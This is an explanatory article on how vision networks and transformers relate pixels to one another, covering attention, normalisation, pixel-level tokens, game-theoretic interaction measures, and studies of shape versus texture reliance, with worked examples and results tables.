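A vision transformer starts much like a convolutional network. In the design by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, weighted sums turn patches into tokens. These sums amount to a convolution whose filters are 16 pixels wide and move 16 pixels at a time. This stage has no threshold, so pixels don't interact yet, and a patch's absolute brightness can pass straight into its token.

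The network then adds to each token a learned vector for its place in the grid, called a position embedding. Without these vectors, reordering the patches would not change the classification. The embeddings start out with no information about rows or columns, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches had similar position embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column.

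### Attention on three tokens

Attention lets tokens exchange information. The network multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It stacks these as the rows of three tables, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key. Each entry of $QK^\top$ is a score for a pair of tokens. To get it, the network multiplies the query of one token by the key of the other, number by number, and adds up the products. For each token, softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the average of all the values with these weights.

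Suppose a picture has three tokens with two numbers each, the first for fur and the second for sky. Token A is (2, 0), all fur. Token B is (1, 1), a patch on the outline of the animal, and token C is (0, 2), all sky. To keep the example simple, the three matrices leave the tokens unchanged. A's scores are 4 with itself, 2 with B and 0 with C. Dividing by $\sqrt 2$ gives 2.83, 1.41 and 0, and softmax gives weights of about 0.77, 0.19 and 0.05. A's output is (1.72, 0.28), which is mostly fur with a little sky.

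If C changes from sky to fur, its score with A rises from 0 to 4. A's weight on itself falls from 0.77 to 0.45, and C gets the same weight. The network now processes token A differently because another patch changed, even though A itself did not.

The scores are interactions in the strict sense. If two tokens have fur values $a$ and $b$ and no sky, their score before the division is $ab$. If both values start at 0, raising just one to 2 leaves the score at 0, but raising both to 2 makes it 4. Each number in a token is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the score expands into a sum of terms of the form $m\,p\,r$, where $p$ is a pixel value from one patch, $r$ is a pixel value from the other and $m$ is a constant set by the learned weights. (Positions and biases add further terms, and normalisation complicates the formula.) Attention therefore multiplies the contents of two patches directly,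 however far apart they are, whereas a convolution compares neighbouring pixels by subtracting them with fixed weights and needs a threshold before they interact.

Two tokens can have a high score without being similar, because queries and keys come from different matrices. A token for a wheel could score highly with a token for a car window. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) splits these matrices into pairs of directions. A pair contributes strongly to the score when the query lines up with its first direction and the key with its second. The method also separates each token into a part $p$ that depends on position and a part $c$ that depends on content. The product of two tokens, $(c_1+p_1)$ and $(c_2+p_2)$, then has four terms, and only $c_1c_2$ compares content with content. The term $p_1p_2$ depends only on where the patches are, so it is the same for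 every picture.

Some attention seems to be fixed regardless of the picture. *Speed-up of Vision Transformer Models by Attention-aware Token Filtering* (2025) found that in the first layer of SigLIP, certain regions receive high attention in every picture, while in the deepest layer the regions vary from picture to picture. Two other transformers showed the same tendency less strongly. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) found that a few tokens in the middle layers of a CLIP model attract a large share of the attention from all the others. Attention lets a network compare patches, but a high attention weight doesn't prove that the network has made a meaningful comparison.

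After attention, each token passes separately through more weighted sums, with a non-linear step between them. There, information from the pixels within a patch can interact with itself and with information the token has taken in from other patches.

### What normalisation removes

Most networks rescale their activations between layers, mainly to make training more stable. The usual methods only partly remove differences in lighting.

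Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts an average from the values in each map and divides the result by a standard deviation. During training, the network calculates the average and standard deviation from a batch of pictures. After training, it uses stored values that are the same for every picture, so it doesn't remove anything specific to one picture, such as its brightness. For example, if the stored average for an edge map is 40 and the standard deviation is 20, an edge response of 60 becomes 1. If the light doubles, the response rises to 120, which becomes 4.

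Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, uses the average and standard deviation of the numbers within a single token. The token (1, 3, 5, 7) has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, so it becomes (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). Doubling every number or adding 10 to each gives the same result, because normalisation keeps only the relative spacing between the token's numbers.

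Layer normalisation cancels a constant added to every number in a token, but it generally doesn't cancel a constant added to every pixel value. Brightening the pixels by $c$ changes the token's $j$-th number by $c$ times the sum of the $j$-th filter's weights, and these sums generally differ between filters. Layer normalisation comes closer to cancelling a drop in contrast. If a patch's pixel values, after the colour normalisation, all shrink by the same factor, the patch's contribution to the token shrinks by that factor too, and layer normalisation would restore it if the token contained nothing else. But the position embedding and bias stay the same size, so they make up a larger part of a low-contrast token.

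Transformers also keep a copy of each token. In the common design, the network normalises each token before attention, then adds the result of attention to the unnormalised copy. This carries information about the token's overall magnitude through the network, though each attention step receives only the normalised version.

### Pixels without a grid

Convolution and patches both build in the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, but transformers can work without it. In *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) gave a transformer each pixel as a separate token, so each token began with just three colour values. The position embeddings started as random vectors, and nothing in the design indicated which pixels were neighbours.

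On CIFAR-100, a small model classified 86.4% of the test pictures correctly when each token was a single pixel, and 83.7% when each token was a patch of 2 by 2 pixels. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, switching from patches to single pixels raised a large model's accuracy from 75.6% to 76.9%. A single pixel contains no information about its surroundings, so every comparison between pixels had to come from attention and the layers after it.

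The network learned some of the locality that its designers had left out. Its early layers concentrated attention on small groups of pixels, more so than the version with patches did, though these groups were sometimes far from the pixel attending to them. Within the first four layers, the pixel in the centre of a picture already attended mostly to pixels of the foreground object.

Shrinking a picture normally blends neighbouring pixels, which could have given the network some information about which pixels were close together. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues shrank the pictures by copying single pixels instead. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.6% for a mid-sized model with pixel tokens, and from 75.7% to 70.5% with 2-by-2 patches. The model with pixel tokens therefore didn't need the blending.

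They also treated pixel values as arbitrary symbols. For each colour channel, the network learned a separate vector for each of the 256 possible values, so the design didn't encode that 127 lies between 0 and 255. Accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 76.1% to 76.6%. This result complicates the simple claim that networks use relationships instead of values. The network evidently learned enough about how brightness levels relate to each other from the pictures alone, but it also did slightly better with a separate vector for every absolute value.

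Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, extended the comparison to larger pictures. They trained networks on ImageNet with smaller and smaller patches, and accuracy rose at every step:

| Network and picture size | 16×16 patches | 8×8 | 4×4 | 2×2 | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base, 64×64 | 68.2% | 76.9% | 80.1% | 80.8% | 81.3% |
| Adventurer-Base, 224×224 | 82.6% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.6% |

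DeiT is a vision transformer. Adventurer uses Mamba instead of attention. Mamba works through the tokens in sequence and needs less computation, which made it possible to use all 50,176 pixels of a full-sized picture as tokens. The Adventurer result is weaker evidence about closeness than the others, because pixels next to each other in the sequence are often next to each other in the picture.

Smaller patches also mean more tokens and more computation, which might explain the improvement. To test this, Wang and colleagues kept the large patches but added extra tokens by interpolating between the existing ones. For DeiT on pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, going from 64 to 1,024 interpolated tokens raised accuracy by 0.1 points, while getting the same number of tokens from smaller patches raised it by 4.2. The improvement therefore came mostly from finer detail. Nearly all of it came before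 the last step, from 2-by-2 patches to single pixels, which added only 0.1 points for Adventurer and 0.5 for DeiT.

Patches remain standard because attention compares every token with every other. With 196 patch tokens there are about 38,000 pairs, and with 50,176 pixel tokens there are about 2.5 billion. Wang and colleagues estimate that one pass through ImageNet on a single processor would take DeiT-Base 968 hours with pixel tokens and about 22 minutes with 16-by-16 patches.

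### Why shuffled pixels still cause trouble

Shuffling the pixels before cutting a picture into patches lowered a transformer's accuracy by 25 points, even with the same shuffle for every picture. Accuracy fell because, as in Mixer, the same weights have to work for all 196 patches, and after the shuffle each patch contains pixels from a different set of scattered positions. A transformer with single-pixel tokens would be unaffected because it would learn a different position embedding for each pixel, so it would not need built-in information about which pixels are close together.

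Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this, and not only the separation of neighbours, explains the loss. They didn't test it directly, but their other results fit. Accuracy was down by only 2.3 points after 10,000 swaps and 5.3 after 20,000, then dropped sharply between 20,000 and 25,000. If each pixel moves at most once, 20,000 swaps leave about 52 of the 256 pixels in each patch where they were, so the shared weights still receive some pixels in consistent positions. After 25,000 swaps, about one pixel per patch is left. The experiments are therefore compatible. A network can learn which pixels are neighbours, but sharing weights between patches only helps if the pixels inside every patch have the same layout.

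### What training rewards

The layers described so far allow a network to compare pixels but don't require it to. A convolutional network could instead learn filters that measure average brightness, and a transformer could do the same in its first step. Training determines how much a network relies on such measurements. One of the main influences is augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures while keeping their labels.

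A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a unit's output is the weighted sum $w\cdot x$ and training reduces the squared difference between this output and a target $y$. Augmentation now adds a random amount $c$ to every pixel value, different each time, with an average of zero and a variance of $v$. The expected error becomes

$$E\big[(w\cdot x-y)^2\big]+v\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)^2.$$

The new term is zero only if the weights sum to zero, as they do in the edge filter. Training with random brightness therefore pushes the unit towards comparing pixels, and the push gets stronger as the brightness varies more. The formula doesn't apply exactly to real networks, which have many layers and usually a different measure of error. But any reliance on overall brightness still makes their outputs vary while the labels stay the same.

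Other alterations discourage other shortcuts. Random crops show the same dog at different positions and sizes, so features that depend on a fixed position become less useful than features that depend on how the dog's parts are arranged. Random colour changes make exact hues less reliable.

The training objective also matters. A classifier gets the same label for a dog facing left and a dog facing right, which favours units that respond to both. In contrastive training, a network learns to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of one photograph and different embeddings to different photographs. Two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, so without random colour changes the network could match many of them by average colour alone.

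Some training objectives reward a network for keeping absolute pixel values. In masked autoencoding, the network receives part of a picture and learns to predict the rest. Nguyen and colleagues pretrained their small pixel-token model this way, hiding 75% of the pixels, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 86.4% to 87.7%. The network has to use relationships between the missing and visible pixels, but it must output actual pixel values, so it would do badly if it discarded overall brightness.

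Augmentation discourages a network from relying only on the properties that it varies, so shifted and mirrored digits didn't help Hosseini and colleagues' network with negatives. More alteration isn't always better. Nguyen and colleagues found no benefit from more elaborate augmentation on CIFAR-100, and randomly changing hue would be a poor choice for a network that has to tell ripe tomatoes from green ones.

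## Can the relationships a trained network uses be measured?

A network's filters and attention scores show that it can compare pixels, but not how much its output depends on those comparisons. Researchers now measure this dependence by hiding parts of a picture, recording how the output changes, and applying a version of a measure of interaction from game theory.

### Hiding two pixels

In the 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a reward among players who had earned it together. Later work extended this to pairs of players, who may earn more or less together than they would separately. For an image model, the players are pixels or patches and the reward is the network's output. $v(S)$ is the output when the pixels or patches in a chosen set $S$ stay visible and all the others are replaced with a fixed masked value.

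Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, measure a classifier's output as the log odds of the correct class, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the probability that the network gives to that class. The log odds are 0 at a probability of 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. The joint effect of two patches $i$ and $j$ is

$$\Delta v(i,j,S)=v(S+i+j)-v(S+i)-v(S+j)+v(S).$$

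This is the effect of revealing $i$ when $j$ is visible, minus the effect of revealing $i$ when $j$ is not. Three functions of two pixels show how it works. Both pixels have the value 1, the masked value is 0, and no other pixels are visible.

| Function | Both visible | Only pixel 1 | Only pixel 2 | Neither | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2-x_1$ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
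| $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The measure therefore detects only interaction in the strict sense. The subtracting filter compares pixels but has a joint effect of zero, so a network could make many such comparisons without the measure detecting them.

Whether two patches "interact" also depends partly on the scale the researcher chooses for the output. Suppose two patches each add 2 to log odds that start at 0. Their joint effect on the log odds is zero. In probabilities, however, the output goes from 0.50 to 0.88 with either patch and to 0.98 with both, which gives a joint effect of −0.28.

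### Adding the rest of the picture

Two patches may work together only when other patches are visible. The interaction of order $m$ is the average joint effect over all sets $S$ of $m$ other patches, which researchers call contexts:

$$I^{(m)}(i,j)=\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\big[\Delta v(i,j,S)\big].$$

Averaging this over all orders gives the Shapley interaction index, a single number for the pair.

For example, a face detector might take three patches, two with an eye and one with a nose, and output 1 only when all three are visible. The two eyes then have a joint effect of 0 when the nose is hidden and 1 when it is visible. A different detector might output 1 when at least one of the three is visible. With the nose hidden, the joint effect of the eyes is then 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the second eye adds nothing to the first. A negative interaction can therefore mean that two patches provide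 the same evidence.

The whole output splits into single effects and pair interactions. If $N$ is the full set of $n$ patches and $\mu_i=v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)$ is the effect of revealing patch $i$ alone, then

$$v(N)=v(\emptyset)+\sum_i\mu_i+\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{m=0}^{n-2}\frac{n-1-m}{n(n-1)}\,I^{(m)}(i,j).$$

The sum counts each pair twice, once as (i, j) and once as (j, i). In the first face detector, the single effects and the interactions of order 0 are all zero. The six terms of order 1 each have a value of 1 and a weight of 1/6, so they add up to the output of 1. In the second detector, the single effects add up to 3 and the six terms of order 0 contribute 6 × 1/3 × (−1) = −2, so the output is again 1.

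This identity holds for any function, including a useless classifier, so by itself it is not evidence about how networks work. It also gives less weight to higher-order interactions. In a picture with 100 patches, an interaction of order 0 counts 99 times as much as an equally strong one of order 98.

### Weak in the middle

To compare the orders, Deng and colleagues averaged the absolute value of $I^{(m)}$ over pairs and pictures, then divided the result by the average for all orders. They did this for seven convolutional networks: AlexNet, VGG-16, four versions of ResNet, and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). They also tested five vision transformers (ViT, DeiT, PVT, TNT and Swin) and networks for text, three-dimensional point clouds or tables of data.

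The curves were typically U-shaped. Interactions were strong when fewer than about 10% or more than 90% of the other patches were visible, and weak when about half were. This shape appeared early in training, for example by the tenth pass through the training data, and remained until the end. Deng and colleagues call it the interaction bottleneck.

They first reported the pattern in a smaller set of networks in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021), where they argue that people do the opposite. A person shown 5% of a horse picture learns very little, and one who already sees 90% of it learns little more from another patch, so most of the useful information comes between those two points. They support this with an example picture rather than a measurement, so the contrast with people is only a plausible suggestion.

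The curves don't show how much of an output comes from interactions. Dividing by the average over all orders removes the overall size of the interactions, so a network that relied almost entirely on single patches could have the same U-shaped curve as one that relied on pairs. The curves also exaggerate the importance of high-order interactions, on the right-hand side of the U, because they omit the weights that reduce the effect of those interactions on the output.

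Averaging over contexts may also account for some of the dip. Suppose two patches have a joint effect of +1 in half of the contexts and −1 in the other half. Their average interaction is zero, even though the network uses them jointly in every context. Deng and colleagues describe middle-order effects as fluctuating strongly with the choice of visible patches. Weak middle-order interactions may therefore come from relationships whose effects change with context and cancel out in the average.

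### Why the middle might be hard to learn

The proposed cause is the number of possible contexts for a pair of patches, which is $u(m)=\binom{n-2}{m}$ at order $m$ in an image of $n$ patches. With 12 patches, a pair has one possible context at order 0, 252 at order 5 and one at order 10.

Training changes a network's weights by following gradients, which give the direction and rate at which a small change in each weight would alter the output. The gradient of an order-5 interaction is the average of 252 gradients, one for each context. If these point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel. The average of $u$ independent values with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{u}$. Combining this with the weights from the identity gives a learning strength of

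$$F^{(m)}\propto\frac{n-m-1}{\sqrt{u(m)}}.$$

For 12 patches, the right-hand side is 11 at order 0, drops to about 0.38 by order 5, and is back up to 1 at order 10.

Deng and colleagues attribute the weak middle orders to large gradient variance, or wide differences in the gradients between contexts. In the formula, though, the variance for a single context is the same at every order, so the cancellation comes entirely from the number of contexts. The proof also assumes that the gradients average zero and, as the 2021 version states, are independent of each other. Deng and colleagues report a test of the first assumption in their supplementary material. The second is harder to accept because contexts overlap. Two random contexts that each contain half of the other patches share about half of their patches, so their gradients are probably related.

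The predicted dip is also far too deep for realistic numbers of patches. With 100 patches, the learning strength in the middle would be about $3\times10^{-15}$ times its value at order 0, which would practically rule out middle-order interactions. To match the measured curves, Deng and colleagues replaced $n$ with a much smaller number, arguing that networks' features are highly redundant. That argument is reasonable, but they could adjust the number to fit the curves, so the close match is less impressive, and the theory is better at explaining why a dip might occur than at predicting its size.

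### Training a network to favour one order

If the order of interactions matters, changing it should change how a network behaves. Deng and colleagues tested this with an additional training objective. They took two random sets of visible patches, the smaller one $S_1$ inside the larger one $S_2$, with shares $r_1$ and $r_2$ of all the patches, and computed

$$v(S_2)-\frac{r_2}{r_1}\,v(S_1).$$

On average, the single effects grow in proportion to the number of visible patches, so they cancel in this expression. Apart from a constant, the remainder comes from interactions, mostly of orders around $r_1 n$. Rewarding the network for classifying pictures from this quantity strengthens those interactions, while penalising confident classifications based on it weakens them.

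"Low-order" networks had a penalty on orders above 70% of $n$, and "high-order" networks had one on orders below 50%. The results below come from two kinds of data. Loss measures error, weighting confident mistakes heavily, and the gap is the difference between training and test loss.

| Network and data | Result | Low-order | Normal | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 pictures | Training loss | 0.093 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
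| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 pictures | Gap | 0.384 | 0.580 | 0.761 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet pictures | Training loss | 0.226 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet pictures | Gap | 1.75 | 2.98 | 3.35 |
| 8-layer network, census table | Accuracy under attack | 44.7% | 39.3% | 2.0% |
| 8-layer network, TV-commercials table | Accuracy under attack | 28.9% | 25.9% | 20.6% |

Low-order networks fitted their training pictures less closely but had smaller gaps. Deng and colleagues conclude that low orders favour generalisation and high orders favour fitting. On pictures, however, the high-order networks fitted no better than the normal ones. A smaller gap also didn't reliably mean higher test accuracy. In the 2021 paper, Deng and colleagues report test accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 87.0% for the low-order AlexNet, 88.5% for the normal one and 88.7% for the high-order one. On Tiny-ImageNet, the low-order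 AlexNet did best with 58.7%, compared with 56.0% for the normal one and 56.1% for the high-order one.

All the accuracies under attack were measured on tabular data, with 12 columns for the census data and 10 for the commercials, and none on an image network trained to favour one order. The high-order figures also match those in the 2021 paper, where the training both penalised low orders and encouraged high ones, so the contrast with the low-order networks may be larger than a penalty alone would produce. The evidence for pictures is less direct. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, found that adversarial perturbations mainly changed high-order interactions in ordinary image networks.

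The researchers also hid patches of the test pictures, either at random or around the edge. High-order networks did much better when the centre stayed whole, while low-order networks did about equally well in both tests. That suggests that high-order networks depend more on arrangement. But objects tend to be near the centre, so hiding the edges also leaves more of the object visible, and the test can't fully separate the two explanations.

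### Which interactions carry over to new pictures?

A relationship that a network uses only on its training pictures is not much help with new ones. To look for relationships that carry over, members of the same research group use a second kind of interaction, which involves a set of patches instead of a pair with a context. An AND interaction adds its weight to the output only if every patch in the set is visible, while an OR interaction adds its weight if at least one is. The order of these interactions is the number of patches in the set, so an AND interaction between two patches has order 2. The measure for pairs would put the same joint effect at order 0.

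Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, tracked such interactions through the training of AlexNet and two VGG networks, using ten random patches per picture. Before the networks began to overfit, their interactions were mostly low-order, and strength decreased as order increased. Once the gap between training and test loss started to grow, the newly learned interactions were mostly medium-order. Cheng and colleagues conclude that interactions that generalise are mainly low-order and those that don't are mainly medium-order.

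The two measures count differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the interaction bottleneck, the claim that networks struggle to learn the middle orders. Cheng and colleagues add up the strengths of all the sets of each size, while Deng and colleagues take averages. Ten patches form 10 sets of one, 252 sets of five and one set of ten, so small strengths scattered over all possible sets would add up to a peak in the middle but look weak when averaged. Networks with random initial weights do have such a peak, so the one that appears during overfitting may also be something close to noise.

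In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) tested generalisation more directly by training two VGG-16 networks on separate halves of the Tiny-ImageNet training set. They counted an interaction as generalisable if it was strong in both networks and had the same sign. More than 70% of the total effect at order 1 passed this test, but only about 33% at order 6. An interaction of order 1 is the effect of a single patch, so the interactions that generalised best were not relationships between patches, though they may well have come from relationships between pixels inside a patch.

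Zhang and colleagues also looked for interactions that recur across pictures. They divided each of 50 photographs of people with glasses into nine parts, such as the left eye and the nose, and computed the interactions in a ResNet-50 trained to detect glasses. On average, the 100 most frequent interactions covered 83% of the strong ones in each face. Nine parts allow roughly a thousand possible AND and OR interactions, so the network used a fairly small and stable selection. Faces are an easy case, though, because every face has the same parts in the same places.

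The evidence that different designs share interactions comes from two pairs of language models, whose interactions overlapped most at orders 1 and 2. For image models, the two VGG-16 networks shared some interactions despite being trained on different pictures, but they have the same architecture, so comparing them doesn't test whether different architectures share interactions.

Ten patches have about 2,000 possible interactions, but in the average picture only 10 to 79 of them were strong, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues hid different combinations of patches and could reproduce nearly all the resulting variation in the networks' outputs using only the 100 strongest interactions. The fitting method favours short lists, which partly explains why so few interactions were needed. The researchers concede that AND and OR interactions are not the only way to describe what a network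 does, and present them as a concise approximation.

### What a hidden patch looks like to a network

All these results depend on the masked value, the number substituted for a hidden pixel. In the third two-pixel function, $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$, with both pixels at 1, the joint effect is 1 if the masked value is 0. If the masked value is 0.5, the function outputs 1 with both pixels visible, 0.5 with only one visible and 0 with neither, so the joint effect is 0.

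For simple functions, researchers can work out which masked value is right. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) lists several such functions, including one with eleven inputs, of which three need a masked value of 1 and eight need 0, so no single value suits every input. For photographs, the right values are unknown, and researchers usually use the average pixel value. This barely changes a patch of grey road but completely removes a patch of white snow. Ren and colleagues note that their group has used the same theory to help learn better masked values, but the bottleneck studies used the average.

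Masking also leaves visible patches on a plain background, with sharp borders that were not in the original picture, and a network's edge filters respond to those borders. These responses might account for some of the strength at low orders, where most of the picture is hidden. Zhang and colleagues avoid artificial borders in the pixels by masking blocks of activations in an early layer instead. They divide the layer into 25 blocks, choose the ten most active as inputs, and always leave the other 15 visible. Even their lowest orders therefore describe how patches interact in a mostly intact picture.

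Researchers can't compute the interactions for every pair and context, so they sample. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, used 50 pictures, 200 pairs of patches per picture and 100 contexts per pair, and state that this follows the 2021 bottleneck study. These 100 contexts are a tiny fraction of those possible, but that probably doesn't explain the dip, because random errors tend to increase an average of absolute values and would make the middle orders look stronger. The distance between patches is a more serious restriction, since the two patches in a pair were never more than two patches apart. Even a high-order interaction, measured with most of the picture visible, is therefore between nearby patches, so the curves don't measure how a network relates distant parts of an object.

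Sumiyasu and two colleagues at Chiba University also provide the main independent check. Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is an author of both bottleneck papers, both papers on generalisation and the paper on attacks. The Chiba group found strong interactions at low and high orders in two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, so the pattern doesn't depend on one laboratory. However, they used the same method, so the pattern might not appear if patches were hidden in a different way.

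Their results were less uniform when they kept the signs of the effects. In correctly classified pictures with no other patches visible, the middle half of the joint effects was entirely positive for the transformer Swin-T but included both signs for ResNet-18. In pictures that Swin-T got wrong, these effects tended to be negative. A second transformer, DeiT-Ti, showed no such difference between correctly and incorrectly classified pictures. Networks with nearly the same U-shaped curve can evidently combine patches in different ways.

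The largest gap comes from using patches as units. An interaction between two pixels inside the same patch counts as part of that patch's single effect, so the measure misses it. Yet in the pixel-swapping test on a vision transformer, the arrangement of pixels inside the patches mattered much more than the arrangement of the patches. A network could detect edges, fur and feathers within each patch and output the sum of the patches' evidence for each class. Its interactions between patches would all be zero, even though its answer depended on thousands of relationships between neighbouring pixels.

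## Do networks use the arrangement of the whole object or only local texture?

Some relationships between pixels are local, such as the pattern of fur or woven cloth. The position of a head above a body is a relationship across the whole object, and a network can detect it only by combining information from distant parts of the picture.

### What small windows can do

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, a network limited to local relationships. BagNet is a ResNet-50 with many of its 3-by-3 filters replaced by single-pixel ones, so that no unit covers more than a small square window. The network scores every class in each window. It then averages the scores over all windows regardless of position, so five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle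 would.

With windows 33 pixels wide, BagNet included the correct class in its five best guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. With 17-pixel windows, it did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%. Local patterns are therefore nearly enough to classify ImageNet pictures, partly because the photographs contain accidental clues. For example, BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it.

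Ordinary networks may still use arrangement even though BagNet can manage without it. To compare them, Brendel and Bethge replaced patches of a picture with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. In BagNet, the effects of replacing each patch separately add up to the effect of replacing them all, if the patches are far enough apart. The same was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between patches.

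### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested what happens when shape and texture disagree. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. The usual summary of the results is the shape bias,

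$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ counts the answers that match the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ those that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which they replaced each photograph's texture with that of a randomly chosen painting. Its shape bias rose to 81%, so convolution doesn't make a preference for texture unavoidable. Small windows were also much less useful on these pictures. A BagNet with 9-pixel windows had the right class among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but, even after training on stylised ones, for only 10.0% of those.

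A network can detect some arrangements of parts and still usually answer with the texture in the cue-conflict test. InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars from windows above wheels, but its shape bias in the test was only 31.2%. Cue-conflict pictures show which cue dominates when shape and texture disagree. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) distinguishes this from how much a network depends on each cue in ordinary photographs, which may be different. Many researchers nevertheless took the cue-conflict result to mean that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture.

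### Was it texture at all?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the result itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the supposed texture also contained colours and pieces of outline, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives further examples of this problem. The texture also covered the background, so the images contained more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

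Burgert and colleagues instead removed one type of information at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture by smoothing fine detail with a filter that mostly preserves edges. Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

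| | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The preference also depends on the task. The same architecture relied more on texture when they trained it on satellite pictures, and networks for medical pictures relied more on colour.

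The comparison between shape and texture is uneven because the experiment removed more of the shape. By the researchers' own measures, a typical setting of the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Each piece is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel windows fit inside one. Even BagNet, which uses no arrangement beyond its 33-pixel windows, would probably do badly on these pictures. The experiment is good evidence that networks can manage without fine texture, but weaker evidence about what they use instead.

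A network could recognise the shapes of an object's parts without using their arrangement, so this dispute doesn't settle whether networks use the whole object. Shuffling nine large pieces of a picture had little effect on how well people or the better networks recognised the object, probably because a dog's head is still recognisable in the wrong corner. A stricter test needs pictures in which the object can't be identified from its individual pieces.

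### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) made visual anagrams, each a pair of pictures built from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

The program that made the pairs used a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, following a written description. At each step, the program predicted which noise to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf. It also rearranged the pieces, predicted which noise to remove to make the new arrangement look more like an elephant, and moved that prediction back to the original arrangement. It then removed a combination of the two predictions, gradually producing pieces that formed a wolf in one arrangement and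 an elephant in the other.

The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs for which a model names both animals correctly. There are nine categories (bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf), so random guessing would solve 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%. A model that relied only on which pieces were present would give the same answer for both pictures, so it would never solve a pair.

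Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models on 72 pairs. The scores ranged from almost nothing to nearly the human level, and the best models were vision transformers that had learned either from pictures without labels, like DINOv2, or from pictures with captions, like SigLIP and EVA-CLIP. Four of the models show how little the score has to do with ImageNet accuracy:

| Model | Learned from | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score | Pairs solved |
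|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | Class labels | 61.3% | 5.5% | 4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 76.4% | 23.6% | 17 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 75.0% | 77.8% | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures alone | 84.1% | 61.1% | 44 |

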